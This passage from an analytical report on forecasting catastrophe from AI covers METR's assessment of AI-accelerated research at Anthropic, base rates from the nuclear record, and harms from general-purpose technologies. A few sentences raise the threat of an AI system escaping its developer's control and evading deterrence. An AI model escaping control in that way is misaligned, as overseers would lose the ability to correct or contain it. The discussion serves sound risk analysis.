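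Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with electricity and computing because defenders have used powerful tools well before. Programs called fuzzers search for software flaws by feeding other programs huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders had the same programs as attackers and better access to their own systems. In biology, even an attacker with expert advice from an AI has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments and suppliers can intervene at any of these steps.

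Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could disrupt security as the early internet did, when self-spreading programs completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They also think that openly available models are at most months behind the best private ones, so keeping a dangerous model private would only briefly delay others from getting similar capabilities.

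Slow diffusion can make attacks more dangerous, because hospitals and power grid operators change slowly, like other organizations. If they take ten years to adopt AI tools for finding and fixing flaws while attackers take ten weeks, the delay that protects workers from sudden unemployment leaves hospitals and power grids exposed. The comparison with electricity would then be right about how organizations behave but misleading about the risk.

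### Can AI speed up its own development?

Another objection is that AI could help build better AI, whereas dynamos could not help build better dynamos. The independent evaluator METR examined this at Anthropic, a leading AI company, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

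METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

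METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

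The result surprised many people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates in three steps how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

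1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. They have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor when computing power is fixed. Progress that is two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labor.
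3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, Cotra thinks that the boost to labor may have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelvefold.

Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. If better models keep increasing the boost, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but this result is sensitive to the assumptions. If experiments matter more than labor, for example, the same speed-up would have taken even more labor, and the next one would be harder. The staff reports are also weak evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool has sped them up.

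In 2025, before METR started this work, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's effects would be slow even if progress in methods sped up without limit, because products, organizations and laws would still take time to change. METR's figures fit this view quite well, because they measure progress on tasks with clear answers, and the link between that progress and wider real-world ability is uncertain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took the same position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, five days after METR published. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but expect slow human and organizational change to hold it back more than any lack of capability.

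The answer is persuasive about economic growth, but less so about catastrophe. Faster research gives attackers better tools sooner, and attackers can use them without waiting for organizations to change. Faster research also makes past experience less useful. If a bank takes three years to learn how one generation of models fails, and developers replace each generation after six months, what the bank learns will be out of date before it finishes.

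AI companies also adopt AI themselves, and faster than anyone else. The AI Futures Project points out that they have skilled staff, face little regulation, and can use a new model as soon as it works. Inside such a company, invention and adoption can happen almost at the same time. A model could escape control there before any hospital or bank had decided whether to buy it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

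### What would make AI abnormal?

Much of the dispute is about whether there are human abilities that AI will never have. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, considers this the only fundamental disagreement left. If AI can eventually do everything people can do, and do it better, displaced workers will have no jobs to move into, and the history of electricity is little help in predicting what happens next. If AI never gains some abilities, people will move to work that requires those abilities, as they have before.

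Alexander and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the two decades self-driving cars took, but teenagers learn to drive in months, some passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. So the delay may reflect how much data current AI needs, which better methods could reduce, rather than a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn from the real world.

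They also distrust arguments based on how rarely the world changes. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided people thinking about the new coronavirus into "growthers," who looked at how fast cases were multiplying and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters," who noted that very bad outcomes are rare and expected this one to be milder. The growthers were right, which shows how forecasters can go wrong by relying on base rates when there is direct evidence that the present case is unusual. But one success doesn't show that growth curves generally beat base rates, as the AI Futures Project concedes by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

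The most important evidence identified in the joint statement is whether companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the next decade. Both camps use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI is deployed that soon, things will not be normal at all, and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They doubt this will happen, because they think building such a system would take years of real-world feedback, not just laboratory work. In late 2025, the three signatories who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

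Recursive self-improvement could also move Narayanan and Kapoor toward the other camp. They wrote in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if companies achieved it, and in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. METR's findings don't show recursive self-improvement, since people still direct the research at Anthropic. But a doubling of the pace, mostly because of AI, would be expected along the way, so it should raise a forecaster's probability that the comparison with electricity will stop working.

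Outsiders may find it hard to tell when that has happened. Both camps agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and both want AI companies to share information with the public quickly. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

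## What catastrophe rate does the nuclear record give?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Estimates of the dead cluster around two totals, as Wellerstein (2020) explains in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*. American investigators in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths, while Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s estimated about 210,000, partly because they included commuters and Korean forced laborers whom the earlier count had missed. Even the higher total is less than 0.01% of the world's population at the time, so the record contains one episode of nuclear use and no catastrophe.

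### Counting the years

A forecaster who treats each year from 1946 to 2025 as a trial has 80 years without nuclear use. The rule of succession then gives a 1/82 chance of use in the next year, or about 1.2%. Multiplying yearly chances, as in the earthquake example, gives an 81/106 chance of 25 more years without use, so the chance of at least one use is about 24%. Counting months instead of years changes the 25-year figure by about 0.2 percentage points, because either unit is short compared with 80 years.

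If the forecaster includes 1945, the record has one year with nuclear use out of 81, and the estimate doubles to 2/83, or about 2.4% a year and 41% over 25 years. Japan couldn't retaliate, so the bombings are weak evidence about war between two nuclear powers. They are more relevant to attackers who expect no nuclear retaliation, such as terrorists.

The 80 years without nuclear use do little to narrow down the yearly chance of use. A run this long would have a 45% chance of happening if the true rate were 1% a year, and a 99% chance if it were 0.01%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower rate, though the two rates differ a hundredfold. It is stronger evidence against high rates, since a 4% yearly chance would produce such a run less than 4% of the time. Below that, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Someone who put the chance in the first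 year at 1 in 1,000, and updated with the simple formula from Davidson's report, would now put it at 1 in 1,080, or about 0.09%. That is less than a tenth of the figure from the rule of succession.

### From crises to war

Researchers can learn more from the years without nuclear war by asking how close some of them came to it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman illustrates this method with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. By then its tires had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began when a tire burst and ruptured a tank. An analyst who had studied the earlier tire failures and punctures could have seen the danger before the crash.

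Hellman applied this method to nuclear war in 2008 and later explained the calculation in a Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. The calculation covers only crises over Cuba.

1. Something happens that could start a crisis. Hellman counts three such events between 1960 and 2010: the American missiles in Turkey that preceded the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is 6% a year.
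2. The event turns into a crisis. One of the three did, which gives 2% a year.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. Hellman puts this at 10% to 50%, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
4. The war becomes full-scale. Hellman uses 10% to 50% again, which gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

The first two steps amount to counting one crisis in 50 years, because the threes cancel (3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50). The third step depends on whose estimate of the odds of war in 1962 one accepts. President Kennedy put them between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at around 1%, which would make the chance of nuclear use only 0.02% a year. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet forces had nuclear torpedoes at sea, and gave little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons already in Cuba. Hellman considers the original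 range a lower bound, since wars can start in other places, and in the later work puts the total risk at around 1% a year.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate the narrower risk that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. They multiply the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm gets through each level of review, then add up the results for different kinds of alarm.

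Between 1977 and 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to check a possible missile launch. Each year, either none or two of these alarms reached the next level. No American alarm is known to have reached the last level, at which the president decides whether to launch. One Russian alarm did in 1995, when a scientific rocket from Norway looked like a submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues therefore have only one case of what leaders do at that point. They start from a uniform prior and update on that case, which gives a 1/3 chance that the next such alarm leads to a launch.

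Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of values. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. They warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that they left out many ways a war could start.

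### Luck or safeguards?

During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface, unaware that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. On one submarine, the temperature had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit and the crew thought they were under attack. The captain reportedly ordered the crew to arm the nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the crew would fire it. But the exhausted captain didn't decide alone, and someone could equally count the second officer as a safeguard that worked.

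In 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly signaled an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The alarm went automatically to at least three higher levels of command, any of which might have spotted the mistake, so the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may be wrong. There is also a good case that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil before firing anything. If so, Barrett and colleagues may overstate the danger on the Soviet side, because they treat Soviet procedures as equivalent to American ones.

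Specialists who have studied many such incidents disagree about them too. In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Pelopidas cites declassified documents and interviews as evidence that the world has been lucky. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that few came close to war, because the people in charge were nearly always careful.

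One calculation can accommodate both views. When historians discover another false alarm, they learn that alarms are more common than they thought, but also that one more ended harmlessly. Suppose there were *k* serious alarms in 80 years and none led to war. The rate of alarms is then *k*/80 a year, and the rule of succession puts the chance that the next one leads to war at 1/(*k* + 2). Multiplying these gives 0.4% a year for one alarm, 1.0% for ten and 1.2% for a hundred. However many alarms historians find, the result stays below 1/80, or 1.25%, which is roughly what we got from counting years. Near misses can raise the estimate above that only if we can judge how close each one came to war, which is what Pelopidas and Tertrais disagree about.

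### What forecasters expect

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

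People who gave low forecasts pointed to the decades without nuclear use and the fear of retaliation, while those who gave high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the toll this report counts as a catastrophe. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the median probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 3.4% among 12 nuclear experts and 1.8% among 88 superforecasters, or about 0.12% and 0.06% a year. The 2022 superforecasters therefore gave 800 million deaths a slightly higher yearly probability than the 2024 superforecasters gave 10 million. The two medians can't both be right unless the risk fell between 2022 and 2024, and a forecaster shouldn't give much weight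 to differences of this size.

Even forecasters with excellent track records disagree widely about nuclear risk. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Forecasters mostly build their records on questions that resolve within six months, and they have had no feedback on forecasts of nuclear war.

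Any long-range forecast also depends on how much the world will change. Hellman assumes a constant yearly risk for the future, but estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. Scouras, another analyst of nuclear risk, considers projections of a decade or more "inherently suspect" because the world changes too quickly, an objection that applies to every 25-year figure here.

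### From nuclear use to catastrophe

Most ways of using a nuclear weapon would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. Williams and colleagues asked how forecasts would change if someone deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon, other than in a test, by 2030. The median expert would multiply their probability of 10 million deaths by 4, and the median superforecaster by 6.7. Multiplying the medians above by these factors gives a rough estimate of 20% for experts and 7% for superforecasters. Both groups therefore think that even after a deliberate nuclear attack, a war would probably kill fewer than 10 million people.

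In 2022 a team of climate and food scientists modeled what larger wars would do to the food supply. In their account, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. They calculated how many people would be without food at the end of the second year.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
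| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses a world population of 6.7 billion, so a catastrophe would mean 670 million deaths. Direct deaths don't reach that number even in the largest war, but when famine deaths are included, every war in the table except the smallest passes it. Whether a nuclear war would be a catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how much soot it produces and how people respond to the loss of food.

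The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The same researchers worked out a best case, in which people eat all the livestock's crops, waste nothing at home and share food equally across the world. There would then be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, which could starve 2.5 billion people under the first set of assumptions. The death toll therefore depends on what the survivors do. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* also treats adaptation as crucial, and discusses foods that could replace failed harvests.

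The soot estimates are disputed too. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and spread around the world, as the models predict. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, and the amount assumed for the smallest war in the table is 250 times as large. Scientists disagree about how far the models can be trusted (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided*).

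The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people and ecosystems would respond. Errors at each stage carry over into the next. The National Academies recommended that government agencies organize comparisons between models, and Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. These uncertainties make it hard to defend a probability of nuclear famine near 0% or 100%, though they don't show that a famine is unlikely.

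The yearly catastrophe rate is the yearly chance of nuclear use, times the chance that the war becomes full-scale, times the chance that a full-scale war kills a tenth of humanity. In the table below, the yearly chances of use come from the bottom of Hellman's range, the count from 1946, and the count that includes 1945. The low and high chances of escalation are also Hellman's. The remaining values are guesses, and those for the chance of killing a tenth of humanity cover a wide range because of the dispute over soot and food.

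| | Nuclear use, per year | War becomes full-scale | Full-scale war kills 10% of humanity | Catastrophe, per year | Catastrophe within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 10% | 20% | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 1.2% | 20% | 50% | 0.12% | 3% |
| High | 2.4% | 50% | 90% | 1.1% | 24% |

The middle row matches the yearly rate from the nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament, but this is weak support, since other middle values would be just as reasonable. The low and high rows are extreme because they combine three low or three high values, but the 80-year record doesn't rule out either. The table also leaves out smaller wars, although a war between India and Pakistan could be a catastrophe on its own if the soot models are right.

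### What survivors can observe

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study the record. Anyone who can study it will find that humanity survived, whether the risk of extinction was tiny or large, so our survival is arguably no evidence that the risk was small. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the way observations are made hides some possible outcomes.

The effect is much weaker for events that leave most people alive. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 1% yearly chance of a great nuclear war and at most one such war. After 80 years, about 45% of the planets have had no war. If each war kills a tenth of a planet's people, 47% of the people still alive are on planets that have had no war, so the experience of the living is a fairly good guide to the planets as a whole. That share rises to 84% if each war kills 85% of a planet's people,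 roughly the toll of the largest war in the famine model, and to 100% if each war kills everyone.

A forecaster can therefore mostly ignore the selection effect when estimating the chance of nuclear use, or of a war that kills about a tenth of humanity. The effect does matter for wars that kill nearly everyone, though philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Some argue that being alive is evidence of low risk, because safer planets have more survivors, and that this would cancel the correction. Near misses are useful here because people survive to study them, even when the war itself would have left no one alive.

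### What carries over to AI

Putting AI in the same reference class as nuclear weapons gives estimated catastrophe rates from 0.004% to 1.1% a year. These estimates all come from the history of one weapon, under two conditions that may not hold for AI.

One is deterrence: a leader who launches nuclear missiles at another nuclear power can expect missiles in return. Fear of retaliation might also stop governments from using AI to attack each other, but it does little to stop a group that expects to stay hidden, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. If deterrence is a large part of why the 80 years passed without a nuclear war, the nuclear rate is too low for those dangers.

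The other is state custody. Nine governments hold all the world's nuclear weapons and guard them closely. If each contributes equally to a 1.2% yearly chance of nuclear use, ten times as many holders behaving the same way would raise it to about 12%. Companies hold the leading AI models, and anyone can download the models that developers publish. Most of these holders can't do anything comparable to launching a missile, so multiplying the rate by their number would greatly exaggerate the risk. The nuclear rate is most useful as a starting point for estimating the risk of conflict between governments that control powerful AI. For accidents and misuse by private groups, a forecaster needs evidence from technologies that private groups have owned.

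## What harm have general-purpose technologies done?

Companies and ordinary people have owned engines, cars and computers for generations, so general-purpose technologies have a long record of accidents and misuse. To count the harm, a forecaster first needs a list of these technologies, and the best-known one is by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory* (Lipsey 2007) dates each technology on the list by when it came into common use in the West.

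| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, ore smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 16th century | Heavy plough, water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, dynamo |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, the Internet, biotechnology |
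| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Lipsey speaks of a "couple of dozen" technologies. The list has 25 entries but is numbered only to 24, because two share the last number. Lipsey included one entry, nanotechnology, for its promise, so only the other 24 had a record to examine. Lipsey and colleagues later merged the computer and the Internet, which would leave 23.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey admit that the boundaries of their list of general-purpose technologies are blurred. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* gives six tests for membership. One is that the technology has no close substitute, which excludes the felt-tip pen, because people use it everywhere but could easily replace it, and includes electricity, because they could not. Lasers pass all six tests but don't appear on the list. The economic historian Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*,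 the book that presented the list, asks why the wheel qualifies when the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever do not.

The omissions of gunpowder and nuclear fission matter more for a count of harm. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, does treat nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, and argues that understanding the industry's development requires considering the bomb. A forecaster who follows Ruttan therefore includes a technology closely related to nuclear weapons in the reference class that was supposed to be an alternative to them.

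### Deaths from roads and smoke

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that motor vehicles have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention. This total includes deaths from crashes, air pollution from traffic and some kinds of lead poisoning, which together now kill about 1.67 million people a year. The paper calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out deaths from lack of exercise, noise and deliberate attacks. The estimate also does not subtract the lives saved by ambulances.

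Motor vehicles have killed roughly 300 to 700 times as many people as the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, depending on the estimate of the bombs' death toll. Every five to nine weeks, crashes alone now kill as many people as the two bombs did.

Power stations, factories and homes burn most of the fossil fuel that vehicles don't. Epidemiologists' estimates of the deaths from outdoor pollution caused by all fossil fuels range from about one million to more than eight million a year, largely because researchers disagree about how deadly a given concentration of fine particles is. Even the lowest estimate means that fossil fuels kill about five times as many people every year as the atomic bombs have killed in total.

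These tolls are huge, but they change slowly. Between 2011 and 2025 the world added more than a billion motor vehicles, while road deaths fell by 9%, or less than 1% a year, according to *WHO new data* from the road safety charity iRAP. (The 21% in WHO's headline is the fall in the death rate per person.) The Taipei Times (2009) reported WHO's first global assessment of road safety, which put the toll at 1.27 million deaths a year and projected that it would nearly double within two decades. Most of that time has passed, and the toll is slightly lower. Some of this stability comes from offsetting regional trends, since WHO reports that deaths fell by 36% in its European region and rose by 17% in its African region.

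The yearly total of road deaths is steady mainly because it is the sum of many separate crashes. If the 1.16 million deaths a year were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by its square root, about 1,100 deaths, or 0.1%. Real crashes can kill several people at once, and recessions and new laws affect many drivers together, so the total moves by more than that, but it doesn't jump tenfold. To kill a tenth of humanity within five years, road crashes would have to become about 140 times as deadly.

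Nuclear deaths, unlike road deaths, do not recur at a steady yearly rate. The higher estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki averages about 2,600 deaths a year over the 80 years since 1945, but no single year's toll was close to that average. A forecaster can use this year's road deaths to predict next year's to within a few per cent, but the same method is almost useless for nuclear deaths.

### Which harms belong to the class?

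Road deaths have a thin tail, meaning that totals far above the usual one are extremely unlikely. But crashes and smoke come from the ordinary use of these technologies, and people also used them to fight wars. The two world wars killed between 57 and 82 million people, which Miner and colleagues point out is about as many as cars have killed. The wars did this in ten years of fighting, while cars took about 130 years.

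A forecaster can exclude the wars by arguing that governments started them and technology only supplied the means. Wars also killed on a vast scale before they were fought with industrial technology. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, many through famine and disease, in a country with no railways and hardly any factories. So some of the people killed in the two world wars would probably have died in a war even without electricity or assembly lines.

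The economists who drew up the list include war among the effects of these technologies. Lipsey chooses bronze as the one example of how a general-purpose technology transforms a society, and his account is mostly about killing. Armies with bronze spears and interlocking bronze shields could surround a smaller force and wipe it out with few losses. This made large armies worth fielding, and large armies made empires of many cities possible. Lipsey dates more or less continuous organized warfare from this point.

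Bekar and colleagues attribute the first truly global trade to the three-masted sailing ship, along with European colonialism and the shipping of enslaved people from West Africa. The same ships carried smallpox and measles to the Americas. Estimates of the deaths there by 1600 vary widely, but some exceed 50 million, around a tenth of the world's population at the time. The reference class of general-purpose technologies would include a catastrophe if those deaths had occurred within five years rather than over a century.

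Chemical weapons account for a comparatively small share of the harm. Gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and the wars' totals already include these deaths. The National Science Board counts chemical engineering as a general-purpose technology but Lipsey does not, so whether chemical weapons belong in the comparison at all depends on which list the forecaster uses.

Even a count of harms that leaves out every war should include climate change, because it comes from the ordinary, peaceful use of steam engines, power stations and cars. Most of the deaths it may cause are still in the future, so it is too early for a forecaster to treat the steam engine's death toll as known.

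The atomic bomb matters most for estimating the chance of extreme harm. It was a direct product of industrial society. The United States built three new cities with plants and laboratories to make it, and an airplane dropped it. If that makes the bomb a harm of industrialization, the whole risk of nuclear war also counts toward the general-purpose class, including a 3% chance of catastrophe within 25 years, the middle estimate from the nuclear record.

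| | Ordinary use only | Ordinary use, wars and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Crashes, pollution, climate change | The same, plus the world wars, colonial conquest and the atomic bomb |
| Share of humanity killed in the worst few years | Under 1% | About 3%, in the Second World War |
| Catastrophes so far | None | None |
| Main source of tail risk | Extreme climate change | Nuclear war |

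General-purpose technologies have not caused a catastrophe by either count, but the two counts suggest very different risks of extreme harm. The class looks safe if we count only ordinary use, apart from an open question about the climate. If we include wars and weapons, the worst episode reached almost a third of the 10% threshold, and the class also produced nuclear weapons, which people cite as its dangerous opposite.

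Whether to count harm from war and misuse should depend on what the forecaster wants to predict. If an AI system helped a terrorist group design a pathogen that killed a billion people, everyone would call that a catastrophe caused by AI, even though people chose to do it. By the same standard, the harm armies did using electricity counts as harm from electricity. Someone who wants to predict only accidents with AI can reasonably leave out wars, but then has to add a separate estimate for war and misuse. A count that includes wars is a better match for the overall chance of catastrophe, after subtracting the share of deaths that would have happened anyway. Nobody knows that share, though the history of electricity gives some idea of how much a general-purpose technology can add to a war.

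### How electricity changed war

People in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce terrible new weapons. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought that a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace, and a 1911 magazine imagined that in the wars of 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. *Engines of power*, by Ding and Dafoe, compares such predictions with what armies and navies later did. The predicted death rays never appeared, and electricity instead changed war in ways that were broad, indirect and late.

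Electricity affected warfare broadly because it had many military uses, few of them dramatic. Searchlights protected harbors from night attacks, electric range finders helped battleships hit distant targets, and radio let admirals coordinate fleets. British codebreakers read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States.

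Much of electricity's contribution to military power came indirectly, through factories. Electric motors on individual machines made mass production possible, and American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Allied planners understood the connection and made Germany's electricity supply one of their top bombing targets.

Militaries were slow to make full use of radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but Germany's air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started to integrate radio in 1899 but took another 15 years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

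Ding and Dafoe also ask which countries gained most. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. German forces had access to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, a narrower technology from the same years. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines than in electricity, because submarines needed a small group of skilled specialists rather than an electrified economy. They conclude that general-purpose technologies favor militaries backed by strong civilian industry. The comparison covers only two countries and two technologies, and they acknowledge the limits of a single case.

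If AI follows electricity's timetable, counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. Ding and Dafoe contrast this with predictions in influential articles of a transformation within ten to twenty years. They think the debate focuses too much on autonomous weapons and too little on communications, intelligence, logistics and manufacturing. They are also cautious about the comparison with electricity, because AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity never could, international politics has changed since 1900, and there is some evidence that each new general-purpose technology takes less time than the last to raise productivity. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws a similar lesson about gradual and staggered change, but holds that AI could also prove revolutionary.

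A long delay between a technology's introduction and its worst harms lowers a risk forecast that ends in 2050 more than it lowers the eventual risk. It also makes a lack of serious harm in the early years less reassuring. Someone judging electricity in 1913, three decades after Edison's first central station, would have seen fires and electrocutions, but nothing like the industrial war of the next three decades.

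Still, the history of electricity gives some support to the view that extreme harm is less likely from AI than from nuclear weapons. Armies that used electricity killed people roughly in proportion to the effort they put in. The killing in the Second World War took six years and the labor of whole economies. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement. AI would resemble electricity in this respect if it made existing armies more efficient, but not if it let a few people kill as many as an army could.

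### One chance in 26

No general-purpose technology has caused human extinction. Applying the rule of succession to Lipsey's 24 technologies gives a 1/26 chance, or about 3.8%, that the next one will.

Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior to the uniform one. It adds half an imaginary case of each outcome to the record instead of a whole one, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. The chance then becomes 0.5/25, or 2%. Neither number is negligible, which may surprise people who compare AI with electricity to reassure others.

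The 2% and 3.8% figures depend heavily on how the forecaster counts past technologies, so they shouldn't be taken as findings about AI. Bekar and colleagues note that some scholars recognize only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with less agreement, computing. Lipsey sorts the longer list into five types: materials, power, information and communication, transportation, and organization. Somebody who shares Mokyr's doubts could extend the list to a hundred by adding items such as screws, pulleys and levers.

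| What counts as one trial | Clean trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and computing | 3 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Lipsey's five types | 5 | 14% | 8.3% |
| Lipsey's technologies | 24 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| An expanded list | 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

All four rows describe a world in which humanity survived, and the estimates differ by a factor of 20 or more. (Nobody could have observed any other kind of world, so a clean record on extinction is weak evidence to begin with.)

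The 24 cases, like the 80 years without nuclear use, provide little evidence to correct a bad starting assumption. If each technology had a 3% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 48% chance that none of the 24 did. If each had a 0.1% chance, that figure would be 98%. To bring the estimate down to 0.1% by counting alone, a forecaster would need 998 technologies that didn't cause extinction with the uniform prior, or 499 with the Jeffreys prior, and history doesn't contain that many general-purpose technologies on any sensible definition.

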